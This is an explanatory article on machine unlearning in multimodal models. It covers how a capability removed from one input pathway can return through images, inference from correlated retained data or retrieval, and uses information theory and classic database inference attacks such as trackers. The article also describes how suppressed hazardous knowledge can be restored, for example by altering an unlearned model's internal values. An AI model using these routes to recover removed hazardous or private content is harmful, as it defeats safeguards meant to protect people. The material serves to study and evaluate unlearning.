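# Removing a Capability from One Input Pathway When Correlated Pathways Still Encode It

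## What it means to remove a capability from one pathway

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows specific knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Developers use it when a person wants their data removed from a model, when a publisher objects to copied text, or when a model has hazardous knowledge, which would help someone cause serious harm, for instance through biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Much of the research on language models has dealt only with text. Researchers ask the model written questions before and after unlearning and compare the answers.

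Current models can receive a request, or the evidence needed to answer it, as typed text, a photograph, a recording, a retrieved document, the result of a tool call or a note stored from an earlier conversation. Each of these is an input pathway, and a type of input, such as text or images, is a modality. Different pathways can convey the same information, as when a face and a name identify the same person, so a removal that holds on one pathway may fail on another. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta et al., 2026) reports that safety or privacy training done in text does not reliably carry over to vision, audio or tasks that combine them.

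For example, a pottery workshop might want to remove the recipe for its secret glaze, Harbour Green, from a model that a developer trained on the workshop's files: the recipe book, captioned photographs of pots, purchase orders for raw materials and the kiln logs. A rival could ask the model for Harbour Green by name, or show it a photo of a green pot and ask what glaze is on it. The rival could also have the model work out the recipe from the purchase orders and kiln logs, or search the web, where a former apprentice has posted it.

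### How a picture and a question become one sequence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into an embedding (a vector of numbers), passes these vectors through many layers, and predicts the next token. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images as input. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes three parts of a VLM: an encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model, and a fusion mechanism that combines signals from the two modalities.

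In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the encoder takes an image 896 pixels on a side and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). This produces a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each with its own vector. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 visual tokens. A final layer converts each token to the width that the language model uses, and the 256 vectors then go into the prompt along with the words of the question. Qwen 2.5 VL, from Alibaba, works in a similar way, and its patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token", in the words of *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Models of this type then process the image and text together in a single stream and produce only text, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains. Other designs keep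 the image vectors separate and let the text layers access them.

A model can therefore reach the same fact through two input pathways. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write two test questions for a fact such as Taylor Swift's place of birth, one that gives her name and one that replaces the name with a photograph. The relation and the correct answer stay the same.

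To answer a question about a picture, a model must recognise the subject and then recall the fact, but it can skip the first step when the question names the subject. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested how the extra step affects recall in 14 VLMs. For each VLM, it excluded images whose subject the model misidentified, then compared the model's answers on the rest with those of a text-only model given the subject's name. For most of the VLMs, the text-only model was the language model inside the VLM. Eleven of the 14 recalled fewer facts from pictures than the text-only model did from names. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, the score fell from 30% with names to 19% with pictures, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 40% either way.

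Venhoff and colleagues found that recall in the text models depended heavily on early layers at the position of the name. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL used those same layers when the subject was shown in a picture. The LLaVA models did not, because the picture became a recognisable subject only in the middle layers, after the layers where recall normally starts. Copying the text model's early-layer outputs into the LLaVA models recovered an average of 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when the outputs were copied into random positions. An edit to the early layers would therefore probably block recall from both names and pictures in Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, but only from names in the LLaVA models. This is a conjecture, since the study tested ordinary recall and did no unlearning.

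### Unlearning and its common methods

An unlearning run starts with a forget set, which holds the content to remove, and a retain set, which holds examples on which the model should stay as it was. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had been trained without the forget set. Retraining it that way is usually too expensive, and Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors cannot do it either, because they lack the original data. Most methods instead adjust the finished model by minimising the sum of a term that penalises the forget-set behaviour and a weighted term that penalises drift on the retain set.

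Gradient ascent is the oldest and crudest of these methods. Training normally adjusts a model to make the text in its data more probable, while gradient ascent adjusts the model to make the text in the forget set less probable. The method doesn't specify what the model should produce instead and has no built-in stopping point, so the output can decay into nonsense and unrelated abilities can suffer.

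Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes down the probability of forget-set answers, as gradient ascent does, but the push weakens as an answer becomes less probable. The loss is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r is the probability the model gives the answer divided by the probability a frozen copy of the original model gives it, and β is a constant that the developer picks. At the start r equals 1 and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β set to 1, the push has dropped to less than a fifth of that by the time the answer is a tenth as probable as it was. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of unlearning, cites a proof that NPO drives a model towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. But probabilities must sum to one, so making one wording less probable makes others more probable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj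 and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of the displaced probability goes to paraphrases of what the developer wanted to remove.

Unlike gradient ascent, preference training towards a false answer gives the model a replacement for the true one. The developer writes a fluent but wrong version of each fact and trains the model to prefer it to the true version. Refusal training is simpler, since it uses ordinary fine-tuning to teach the model to answer every forget-set question with something like "I don't know".

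Representation misdirection (RMU) trains a few neighbouring layers so that forget-set text produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while retain-set text produces the same activations as before. Later layers then receive little usable information when the input concerns the forbidden topic.

All of these need examples, which must be in some modality. The workshop's forget set would most naturally be written questions about Harbour Green. Liu and colleagues point out that a deletion request may identify its target in one modality while later users ask about it in another.

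### Four meanings of "removed"

Suppose the developer has run one of these methods and reports that the recipe is gone. In the weakest sense, this means that the model, when asked for Harbour Green, declines or says it has no such information. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* that a model trained this way may refuse to answer an open-ended question but still pick the right answer from a list.

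A stronger reading is that the model cannot recall the recipe, however it is asked. Chen and colleagues test for this with forced choices in which the model cannot refuse. They note that the true answer should not rank first, but it should not reliably rank last either. If the model always ranks the true recipe last out of four, a rival can use that pattern to identify it.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) draws the line between hiding and erasing at this same level. It counts a capability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back, and as erased if it comes back only after further training. NPO and RMU count as erasure on that criterion. Yet Ren and colleagues class RMU among the methods that only suppress capabilities, and Shankar and colleagues say the same of most gradient-based methods. They cite an experiment in which other researchers altered an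 unlearned model's internal values without changing its weights, and its score on a test of hazardous biology returned to 64.7%, against 64.4% before unlearning. The labels conflict more than the findings do, because a capability can be inaccessible to every prompt and still return when someone alters the model's internal values.

A third meaning is that the model's internal states no longer carry the information. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) analyzes this mathematically by splitting the model into a backbone, which computes the internal states, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Changing the decoder can make the amount of information visible in the output arbitrarily small, but the amount left in the internal states has a lower bound that depends only on the backbone, so changing the decoder cannot lower that bound. The same concern applies to the common shortcut of freezing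 the original weights and training a small add-on module to do the forgetting. Qiu and colleagues note that switching the module off restores the original model.

The fourth meaning concerns the whole system, which includes filters, search tools and stored documents as well as the model. Here "removed" means that nobody using the system can get the recipe from it. Either this meaning or the third can hold without the other. An output filter might catch every mention of the recipe while the model still contains it. The filter itself has to contain something like the recipe to recognise it, a difficulty that Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) raise in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* about filters for a copyrighted character such as Spiderman. They also argue that even a model retrained without the data, the result that Shankar and colleagues call "true forgetting", may produce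 something resembling what its developer took out. For example, a model trained on many phone numbers may still generate one that was completely deleted from its training data.

### Three routes of return

Removed content can remain accessible through another input pathway that leads to the same stored knowledge. If the developer suppresses the recipe for questions that contain the words "Harbour Green", a photo of the pot can still reach that knowledge by a path that the training didn't change. This requires no new information or reasoning. Whether it happens depends on how the particular model processes images and which part of the model the edit changed.

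Another route is inference from correlated evidence. Suppose the recipe has been removed from every pathway, but the purchase orders and kiln logs were in the retain set. The workshop makes only two glazes, and it prints the recipe of the other, a clear glaze, on a leaflet as 40% feldspar, 30% silica, 20% chalk and 10% kaolin. From the number of pots in the kiln logs, the rival estimates that the workshop used 150 kg of clear glaze in a year. The rival then subtracts the ingredients of that 150 kg from the amounts purchased, which leaves the approximate proportions of the removed recipe.

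| Material | Bought (kg) | Used in the clear glaze (kg) | Left for Harbour Green (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldspar | 102 | 60 | 42 |
| Silica | 74 | 45 | 29 |
| Chalk | 47 | 30 | 17 |
| Kaolin | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Iron oxide | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last column adds up to 100 kg, so its figures are also the recipe's percentages. Spillage and leftover stock would make the figures less exact without hiding them. The model may do the subtraction itself, or it may list the orders and leave the subtraction to the rival. Unlearning aimed at the recipe prevents neither, because the subtraction starts from purchase orders and kiln logs that the developer meant to keep. Bogen and colleagues describe a more serious case of the same kind. A developer retrains a model without one person's records, but when a user types in that person's address and demographic details, the model infers something about their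 health from the records of similar people.

The remaining route is resupply from outside. The model searches the web, finds the apprentice's post and repeats the recipe. The state of the model's weights hardly matters, since the content arrives with the request. Bogen and colleagues call this "ununlearning", a term from earlier work, because material placed in the prompt lets the model act as though it had never forgotten. In practice, the routes mix. If a search finds only the purchase orders, it resupplies the evidence, but the model still has to infer the recipe.

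The remedy depends on which route is involved. Adding pictures to the forget set might block another route to the same stored knowledge, but it would not change the purchase orders. Only a control on the search tool or its results could keep the apprentice's post from reaching the model.

### The parallel with databases, and where it is loose

Database designers and census offices have long faced the middle problem. They publish views of their data, such as tables of totals, while keeping some values secret, such as one household's income. An inference channel is any way of deriving a secret value from the published views combined with what readers already know. Deleting the secret cell does not protect it if the cells around it determine its value.

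Here, the secret is the recipe, and the views are everything the model will produce in response to any input, through any pathway. The prior knowledge is what a competent potter could guess anyway, for instance that a pale green glaze probably contains a little iron. Prior knowledge sets the baseline inference, which is what someone could guess without the source under test. Any claim that a model has leaked a secret has to be measured against that baseline. If a model that never saw the workshop's files gets as close to Harbour Green as the unlearned model does, the unlearned model has leaked nothing.

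The parallel is inexact in two ways. First, a model has no list of records to delete from. Bogen and colleagues observe that one can find and delete an item in the training data, as in a database, but only before training. Afterwards, the item's influence is spread through weights that also serve other purposes. Second, the census office can list the tables it has published and check which of them bear on a secret cell. A model's developer has no such list, and so cannot be sure of having found every pathway that still encodes the capability.

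The other difference is that a database holds facts, whereas a capability is partly a skill. Qiu and colleagues distinguish requests to forget particular passages from requests to forget a whole entity, which may be as abstract as a bias or a capability. Developers usually handle the second kind by unlearning a sample of passages about the target. That may be enough to remove a recipe, but it is much less clear that it would remove a general grasp of how glazes behave in the kiln. No single passage contains that knowledge, and a model could use it to look at a photo of the pot and propose a mixture that fires to the same green, which would serve the rival as well as the original recipe. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the skill too, and the model would then be of little use to other potters.

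## What the proofs say about deleting one of several correlated sources

A developer who deletes one source of a secret needs to know how much the remaining sources still reveal. Information theory measures this in bits. Its theorems apply to any set of sources, whether database tables or a model's input pathways, but they depend on assumptions about the data and about whoever is trying to infer the secret.

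### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose the rival wants to know one thing about Harbour Green: whether the workshop fires it with plenty of oxygen in the kiln or with very little. If the two seem equally likely, the rival lacks one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Entropy measures this kind of uncertainty. For a secret S whose possible values s have probabilities p(s), it is

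H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Two equally likely values give 1 bit of uncertainty, and 1,024 equally likely recipes give 10 bits. A rival who is already 90% sure of the firing has only 0.47 bits left to learn. The probabilities are those the observer assigns before seeing the source, so they quantify the baseline inference.

The mutual information between the secret and a source X is the average drop in entropy when the observer sees X:

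I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X)

It is zero when X leaves the odds of every value of S unchanged, and it equals H(S) when X settles the matter.

Suppose that the kiln log and a photograph each indicate the right firing 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Either one alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it provides 0.53 bits. The two agree 82% of the time, and when they agree they are right in 98.8% of cases, which leaves about 0.095 bits. In the other 18% of cases they disagree and the rival has even odds, which leaves a full bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1, or about 0.26 bits, so the two sources together provide 0.74 bits.

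Deleting the kiln log therefore removes 0.21 bits and leaves 0.53. The rival's best guess is still right 90% of the time using the photograph alone, the same as with both sources (the 81% of cases where both are right, plus half of the 18% where they disagree). The rival loses only the ability to tell reliable guesses from unreliable ones. If there were a third source of the same quality, the three would provide 0.86 bits and a majority vote would be right 97% of the time. Deleting one of the three would then raise the rival's error from 3% to 10%, still far below the 50% error of someone with no sources.

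### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The workshop could instead stamp each pot with a 0 or a 1 and write a second bit, chosen by coin toss, in the recipe book. The second bit determines whether to read the stamp as it stands or reverse it. The firing is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither bit alone provides any information about the firing, but together they determine it, so deleting either source removes all the information about the firing.

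Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to describe both cases, now known as partial information decomposition. Information about the secret is redundant if both sources provide it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it appears only when someone combines them. For sources A and B, the amounts satisfy

- I(S;A) = redundant + unique to A
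- I(S;B) = redundant + unique to B
- I(S;A,B) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Deleting A removes the information unique to A and the synergistic information. The redundant information survives, along with any information unique to B. The table gives the amounts in bits for a one-bit secret.

| Sources | A alone | B alone (left after deleting A) | Together | Redundant | Unique to A | Synergistic |
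|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perfect copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two copies, each 90% correct | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Only A has the secret | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The decomposition has four unknowns but only three equations, so it also needs a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about each possible value of the secret, then averaging over the values. By this measure, the extra 0.21 bits from a second 90% copy count as synergy, an odd label for a source that merely confirms or contradicts the first. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the measure doesn't fully capture redundancy and proposed another. The dispute matters less than it might seem for someone deleting a source,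 because the information that remains is I(S;B), which is the same under every definition.

Researchers have since applied the decomposition to modalities and to audits of unlearned models. In *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) give sarcasm as an example of synergy, since it often shows in a cheerful face combined with a negative tone of voice. They stress that the mix varies from sample to sample and that averages over a dataset hide this variation. A removal that looks thorough on average may therefore fail for items whose picture and caption convey the same information. Synergy creates a different risk, because a developer who tests text and images separately could miss what only the combination reveals.

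With three or more sources, the decomposition fails. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) proves this using two independent random bits and their exclusive-or as the three sources, and all three bits together as the target. The target contains only two bits of information, because any two of the sources determine the third. But no two sources share any information, so each appears to contribute one bit, for a total of three. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems with identical parts but different totals, so no formula can recover the total from the parts. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that several properties researchers wanted from a decomposition measure cannot all hold at once.

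A model that takes text, images, search results and stored notes has at least four sources, so a developer can't rely on a clean breakdown of what each pathway contributes. A removal has to reduce the mutual information between the secret and all the remaining pathways taken together, and that quantity is still well defined.

### Why useful answers leak

Developers usually want to keep some abilities that are related to the secret. The data-processing inequality limits how far they can do so without a leak. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it for a chain in which one variable depends on another only through a third. Let K be the material that the developer keeps, and let Y be anything that someone can work out from K. Then Y cannot carry more information about the secret S than K does:

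I(S;K) ≥ I(S;Y)

Suppose customers ask whether a chipped pot will keep its colour if they refire it in an ordinary electric kiln. The answer depends partly on how much oxygen the original firing had. If the refiring and oxygen questions each have two equally likely answers, and those answers match 80% of the time, the mutual information between them is 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits. If the kept material always gives the right answer about refiring, it leaks at least 0.28 bits about the original firing, whichever unlearning method the developer chose.

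The developer can reduce the leak by making the answers less accurate. If the model is right about refiring only 75% of the time, with random errors, its answers match the secret 65% of the time and leak 0.07 bits, but they carry only 0.19 bits about refiring instead of 1. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) treats the choice of what to release as an optimisation problem, measuring both leak and usefulness as mutual information. The solution is a curve, defined in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) as the smallest possible leak for each required amount of useful information.

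Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015), in *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*, prove that if the secret and the useful quantity are single bits and are correlated at all, a release that leaks nothing about the secret reveals nothing about the useful quantity either. The result need not hold when the useful data can take more values. For example, a photograph might clearly suggest a firing with little oxygen, clearly suggest plenty, or be too blurred to tell. If the two clear results are equally common and equally reliable, the developer can reveal whether the photograph is clear without leaking anything about the firing. How much useful information a removal destroys thus depends on whether the useful part of the data can be separated from the part that bears on the secret.

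### From bits to wrong guesses

A leak of 0.28 bits is hard to picture. Fano's inequality translates it into a minimum error rate for anyone trying to guess the secret. Scarlett and Cevher explain the reasoning in two steps. To remove all remaining doubt after a guess, an observer would first have to learn whether the guess was right. If it was wrong, the observer would also have to learn which of the other values was correct. With e for the error rate, M for the number of possible values and h(e) for the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e, this gives

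H(S|guess) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

For a secret with two equally likely values, the last term is zero, so h(e) must be at least 1 minus the leak. If the leak is 0.28 bits, every observer is wrong at least 20% of the time, and if it is 0.53 bits, at least 10% of the time. Fano's inequality gives only a minimum error rate, and even the best possible guesser may do worse. For the 0.74 bits from the kiln log and photograph together, the minimum is about 4%, but the best possible guesser is wrong 10% of the time.

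With many equally likely values, a simpler form is e ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M, where I is the leak in bits. If the rival starts with 1,024 possible recipes and the model leaks 4 bits, the rival picks the wrong one at least half the time. But a potter doesn't need the exact recipe. Scarlett and Cevher also give a version for approximate recovery, which replaces M with M divided by the largest number of values that count as close enough to any one guess. If 16 recipes are close enough, the minimum error falls from 50% to 17% for the same leak. A developer's report that a model can no longer produce the exact answer may therefore be very weak evidence that it can't produce a good substitute.

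Makhdoumi and colleagues prove more broadly that the mutual information limits how much the release can improve an observer's guesses, under any bounded way of scoring them. A leak close to zero is therefore a strong guarantee against every kind of inference.

### When a published view leaks nothing

Database theorists have asked when the leak is exactly zero. Miklau and Suciu (2006), in *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange*, define a secret as perfectly secure if publishing a view of the database leaves the probability of every possible secret answer unchanged:

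P(secret = s) = P(secret = s | view = v), for every s and v

The running example is a staff table with names, departments and phone numbers. The company sends names and departments to one partner, departments and phone numbers to another, and wants to keep secret which person has which number. A reader with both lists can't compute the pairs, but if each department has four people, they can guess anyone's number with a 25% chance of success, so the secret isn't secure. Even a list of names alone reveals a little about the phone numbers, because it shows how many records there are. By contrast, the names of the managers reveal nothing about the names of the people in human resources.

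Checking the definition directly would mean computing probabilities for every possible answer. Miklau and Suciu replace this with a test that involves no probabilities. They call a record critical for a question if removing it from some possible database changes the answer. They prove that a secret is secure for every assignment of probabilities to the records if and only if no record is critical for both the secret and the view. The managers' records are critical for the list of managers and the human resources records are critical for the other list, so the two lists share no critical record.

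The theorem implies that a secret that passes the test against each view separately also passes against all of them together, so people cannot learn anything about it by pooling their views. The stamp and the note are consistent with this, even though each revealed nothing until someone combined them. The theorem requires security for every assignment of probabilities, and the exclusive-or is secure only when the odds are exactly even. If the note meant "reverse" 60% of the time, the stamp alone would shift the odds of the firing. The stamp is critical for the secret, so the secret fails the test against the stamp alone.

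These results assume that each record appears independently of the others, which Miklau and Suciu call "a limitation". They show that if each person can have only one phone number, publishing Ana's number also reveals that no other number is hers, although the records for those other numbers play no part in the published view. They also show that if the reader knows exactly how many records the database has, perfect security is impossible except for trivial secrets or views. Miklau and Suciu extended their theorem to cover such prior knowledge in specific cases, but left arbitrary correlations as an open problem.

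The test is also hard to apply to a trained model. Training spreads each record's influence through the weights, so almost any record could be critical for almost any output. Miklau and Suciu note a similar difficulty with totals and averages. Under their definition, a secret is never secure given a view if both involve a total over a common record. They suggest measuring small leaks instead of forbidding them, which is probably the only realistic aim for a model too.

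### Why correlation forces assumptions

*No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) proves that no useful method can protect a secret under every possible correlation in the data. If a published result is useful, a reader can use it to reliably tell apart at least two possible databases. Suppose the secret is a yes-or-no fact, and it is "yes" in one database and "no" in the other. Nothing in the method rules out a world in which these are the only two databases possible and are equally likely. In that world, a reader who could only guess at the secret beforehand learns it from the result. To be safe in every possible world, the result would have to look the same for every database, which would make it useless.

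In their example, Bob lives with nine relatives, and a contagious disease has infected either the whole household or nobody, so the number of cases is 0 or 10. Suppose a health office publishes this number after adding random noise from the Laplace distribution, the usual choice, which shifts it by two people on average. This satisfies differential privacy, a guarantee that published results change little when one person's record is added or removed. Yet a reader who assumes that Bob is ill whenever the published number is above five will be right about 96% of the time. Deleting Bob's record wouldn't help much, because the other nine records would still reveal whether he is ill.

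Retraining without the deleted data, the usual goal of unlearning, has the same weakness. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) point out in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* that this goal protects the deleted records only if the remaining records carry little information about them. That implicit assumption is false in Bob's case. They propose a definition based on what the system stores after unlearning, and prove that if the system relies on a subset of the data chosen before any deletion request, what remains of that subset leaks no more about the deleted records than the full remaining data would. Storing less can therefore help, but only if the subset leaves out the correlated records. In the workshop's case, a model that never used the purchase orders couldn't leak the recipe through them.

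A claim that a removal holds is incomplete until the developer says which correlations it allows for. For example, a removed recipe might be safe from a rival who has only the model's answers but not from one who also knows the recipe for the clear glaze. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies leakage bounds to language models' answers and proves that enforcing such bounds makes a model less useful.

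### Where the proofs stop

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when a model occasionally reveals everything. Suppose a model outputs the full recipe in one out of every hundred answers and otherwise reveals nothing. With 1,024 equally likely recipes, the leak is only 0.1 bits per answer. But if the answers are independent, a rival who asks a hundred times has a 63% chance of seeing the recipe. A bound on the leak from a single answer is a weak guarantee for a whole conversation unless the developer also limits how many questions someone can ask.

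The theorems also don't account for how much computation an inference requires. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans by Shannon's measure, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decode them, but they are useless to an observer who can't break the code. The paper therefore defines usable information as how much seeing the source improves the best prediction an observer can make with the methods available to them. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation alone, such as decoding a message.

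For unlearning, mutual information can exaggerate the danger, because the kept material may in theory determine a secret that nobody could feasibly work out. But a test with a weak observer can underestimate the danger, because a stronger observer with the same material will predict at least as well and perhaps much better. A model can also do the computing for the user. If it takes great skill to work out the answer about refiring from the kiln logs, the logs alone may be of little use to the rival, but once the model outputs the answer, the rival gets those 0.28 bits with no effort.

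The theory fits skills least well, because every result so far concerns a secret with a list of possible values, such as a firing method or a phone number, and the ability to design glazes has no such list. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show how badly the classical measures handle skills. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, using no human games, only the rules and a learning procedure. Both are simple to describe, so classical information theory implies that it learned almost nothing. A model might likewise regain a deleted skill by practice or by reasoning from basic principles, even if no remaining record contained any information about the deleted examples.

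Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It counts what a program such as AlphaZero learned. However, they caution that it doesn't measure whether that structure is relevant to any particular task, so developers can't yet use it to check whether a specific skill is gone.

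## Redacted databases and genomes: how withheld entries were worked out

Computer scientists took up the inference problem around 1970, when organisations began to keep personal records in databases that people could query directly. A hospital might let doctors open a patient's file but give its administrators only counts and averages. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) reports that until the late 1970s nearly every protection researchers studied seemed easy to get around, too restrictive or too expensive to run. The attacks from those years used little more than addition and subtraction.

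### Subtracting one answer from another

The obvious protection is to refuse questions about small groups. In a database of n people, the system sets a threshold k and gives a total only if the group has at least k and at most n − k members. The upper limit is needed because subtracting the total for everyone except one person from the total for everyone reveals that person's figure.

In *The Tracker*, Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed that refusing queries about very small groups achieves little. Their example is a university college with 12 people, where the system refuses any query that matches fewer than two of them. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the system won't give the total salary of female computer science professors. But it will give the total for all women, $90,000, and the total for women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The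 difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The questioner can confirm that the two groups differ by only one person by asking for their counts, which are five and four.

The second group, the women who are not computer science professors, is a tracker, a group used to pad a forbidden question until the system accepts it. Schlörer had found this version earlier, but it needs a new tracker for each victim. Denning and colleagues added a general tracker, which works against any person or small group in the database. Any group with between 2k and n − 2k members can serve as one, including the seven men here. The men earn $104,000 and the women $90,000, for a total of $194,000. The questioner then asks for the total salary of "men or female computer science professors", which is $119,000, and of "women or female computer science professors", which is $90,000. Those two answers count Dodd twice and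 everyone else once, so subtracting $194,000 from their sum again leaves her salary of $15,000.

Denning and colleagues prove that a general tracker exists whenever n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. Real databases easily meet the second condition. In a medical database that Schlörer examined, ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Raising the threshold k doesn't help much, since a pair of trackers still works until k passes a third of n, and by then the system is refusing most questions. Denning and colleagues conclude that a database cannot both give exact statistics for arbitrary groups and keep individual records completely secret.

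A model that refuses any question naming a forgotten item has the same weakness, because it checks each request separately and the padded questions look harmless. But trackers need exact answers. If each of the two salary totals could be off by 5%, subtracting them would put Dodd's salary anywhere between about $7,000 and $23,000. The attack therefore works well on a model that can reproduce the workshop's purchase orders to the kilogram but poorly on one that can give large totals only roughly.

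Another idea was to restrict how far the groups in different questions may overlap. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) considers a database of nine political donors, classified by industry, party, region and how much the administration favours them. The database gives only 12 totals, each for a group of three donors. Donors in the sugar industry gave $120,000 in total, and those in the north-east gave $90,000. The two groups have two donors in common, so the remaining donor in the sugar group gave $30,000 more than the remaining donor in the north-east group. Further comparisons of this kind express every donation in terms of the first donor's, and the last equation fixes that one at $60,000, which determines the other eight.

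Tighter limits on overlap slow an attacker down. If every question covers exactly ten people and no two questions share more than one person, the theorems of Dobkin and colleagues imply that an attacker with no prior knowledge needs at least 10 questions, and that 19 are enough in a database of 91 or more people. But Denning and Schlörer dismiss overlap limits as impractical. Researchers routinely want totals for everyone, for men and for women, and the first group contains the other two.

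### Four hidden salaries

Published figures can reveal a lot about withheld values without determining any one of them. *Lower Level Inference Control in Statistical Database Systems* (Lipton and Wong, 1984) gives a table of four people with the last column hidden.

| Name | Sex | Profession | Salary (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalton | F | Electrical engineer | 36 |
| Jones | M | Programmer | 20 |
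| Rankin | M | Electrical engineer | 18 |
| Smith | F | Programmer | 26 |

The database releases the total of the salaries, which is 100, and the averages for the men and the programmers, which are 19 and 23. The two men, Jones and Rankin, therefore earn 38 together, and the two programmers, Jones and Smith, earn 46. If Jones earns j, Rankin earns 38 − j, Smith earns 46 − j, and Dalton earns the remaining 16 + j. Since no salary is negative, j lies between 0 and 38, so Dalton's salary is between 16 and 54. With only the total, the range would have been 0 to 100.

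Outside knowledge narrows the range further. If readers know that nobody in the office earns less than 10, j must be between 10 and 28, which puts Dalton's salary between 26 and 44. Jones can work out everyone else's salary exactly because he knows his own. The number of published figures is a poor guide to how exposed the secret is. The office could also publish the average for women, 31, and for electrical engineers, 27, without revealing anything more, because both already follow from the first three figures.

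Someone who tested only whether people could state Dalton's exact salary would conclude that it was still secret. Many tests of unlearning have the same weakness, because they measure only whether a model produces the deleted answer.

### Columns that determine other columns

Withheld entries can also be worked out without totals, by using a functional dependency, which exists when the value in one column fixes the value in another. *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, a UC Davis project description, gives the example of job titles and pay. Two vice-presidents may earn different amounts, so job title does not determine salary across the whole company, and someone checking only the database's general rules would find no dependency. But everyone in a junior rank may earn the same. A reader who knows the pay of one person in that rank then knows the pay of the others, even if the salary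 column is hidden.

These dependencies are not always the ones a designer would expect. In another example from Lipton and Wong, a personnel file lists marital status, type of dwelling, car, occupation and salary, and the security manager has to hide salary and dwelling. The manager studies similar populations and finds that car strongly predicts salary but occupation, surprisingly, predicts it only weakly. So the manager also hides the car and can still publish occupation.

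The manager also finds that single people nearly always live in apartments, and therefore blanks out the marital status of anyone who is single. But readers know that the possible values are single, married, divorced and widowed, so when they never see "single", they conclude that most of the blanks mean "single". To confuse them, the manager has to blank out the rarest of the other three values as well. Refusal training can create the same problem. If a model answers questions about every glaze except one, the rival can work out which glaze the workshop wanted to hide.

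Some inferences depend on facts that the database doesn't hold. Lipton and Wong describe a reader who sees that the number of male programmers equals the number of male programmers over 30. If the reader knows that John Smith is a male programmer, they can infer that he is over 30. *NCSC Technical Report*, written by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, notes that many researchers made a "closed-world assumption", under which people infer things only from what is in the database. It rejects this assumption as unrealistic because an adversary will also use common knowledge and expertise in the field.

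The report classifies inference channels by how conclusively they reveal the secret. A deductive channel, such as the tracker, gives a strict proof. An abductive channel would give a proof if the reader assumed some plausible extra facts, such as everyone in a rank earning the same. A probabilistic channel only raises the odds of the secret above a limit that the owner has set. Language models are exposed to all three, and the closed-world assumption fits them even worse than it fits databases, because a model trained on much of the web can apply its own common knowledge to whatever the developer kept, while a database relies on the reader to supply that knowledge.

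### Hiding other cells to protect one

Statistical agencies have long used a remedy called complementary suppression when they publish tables. Suppose an agency publishes sales, in millions, for three counties, and one firm makes nearly all the pottery sales in North. The agency must withhold that figure because it would reveal the firm's sales to competitors.

| County | Bakeries | Breweries | Potteries | Total |
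|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 7 | 5 | hidden | 20 |
| South | 4 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| East | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Total | 21 | 17 | 16 | 54 |

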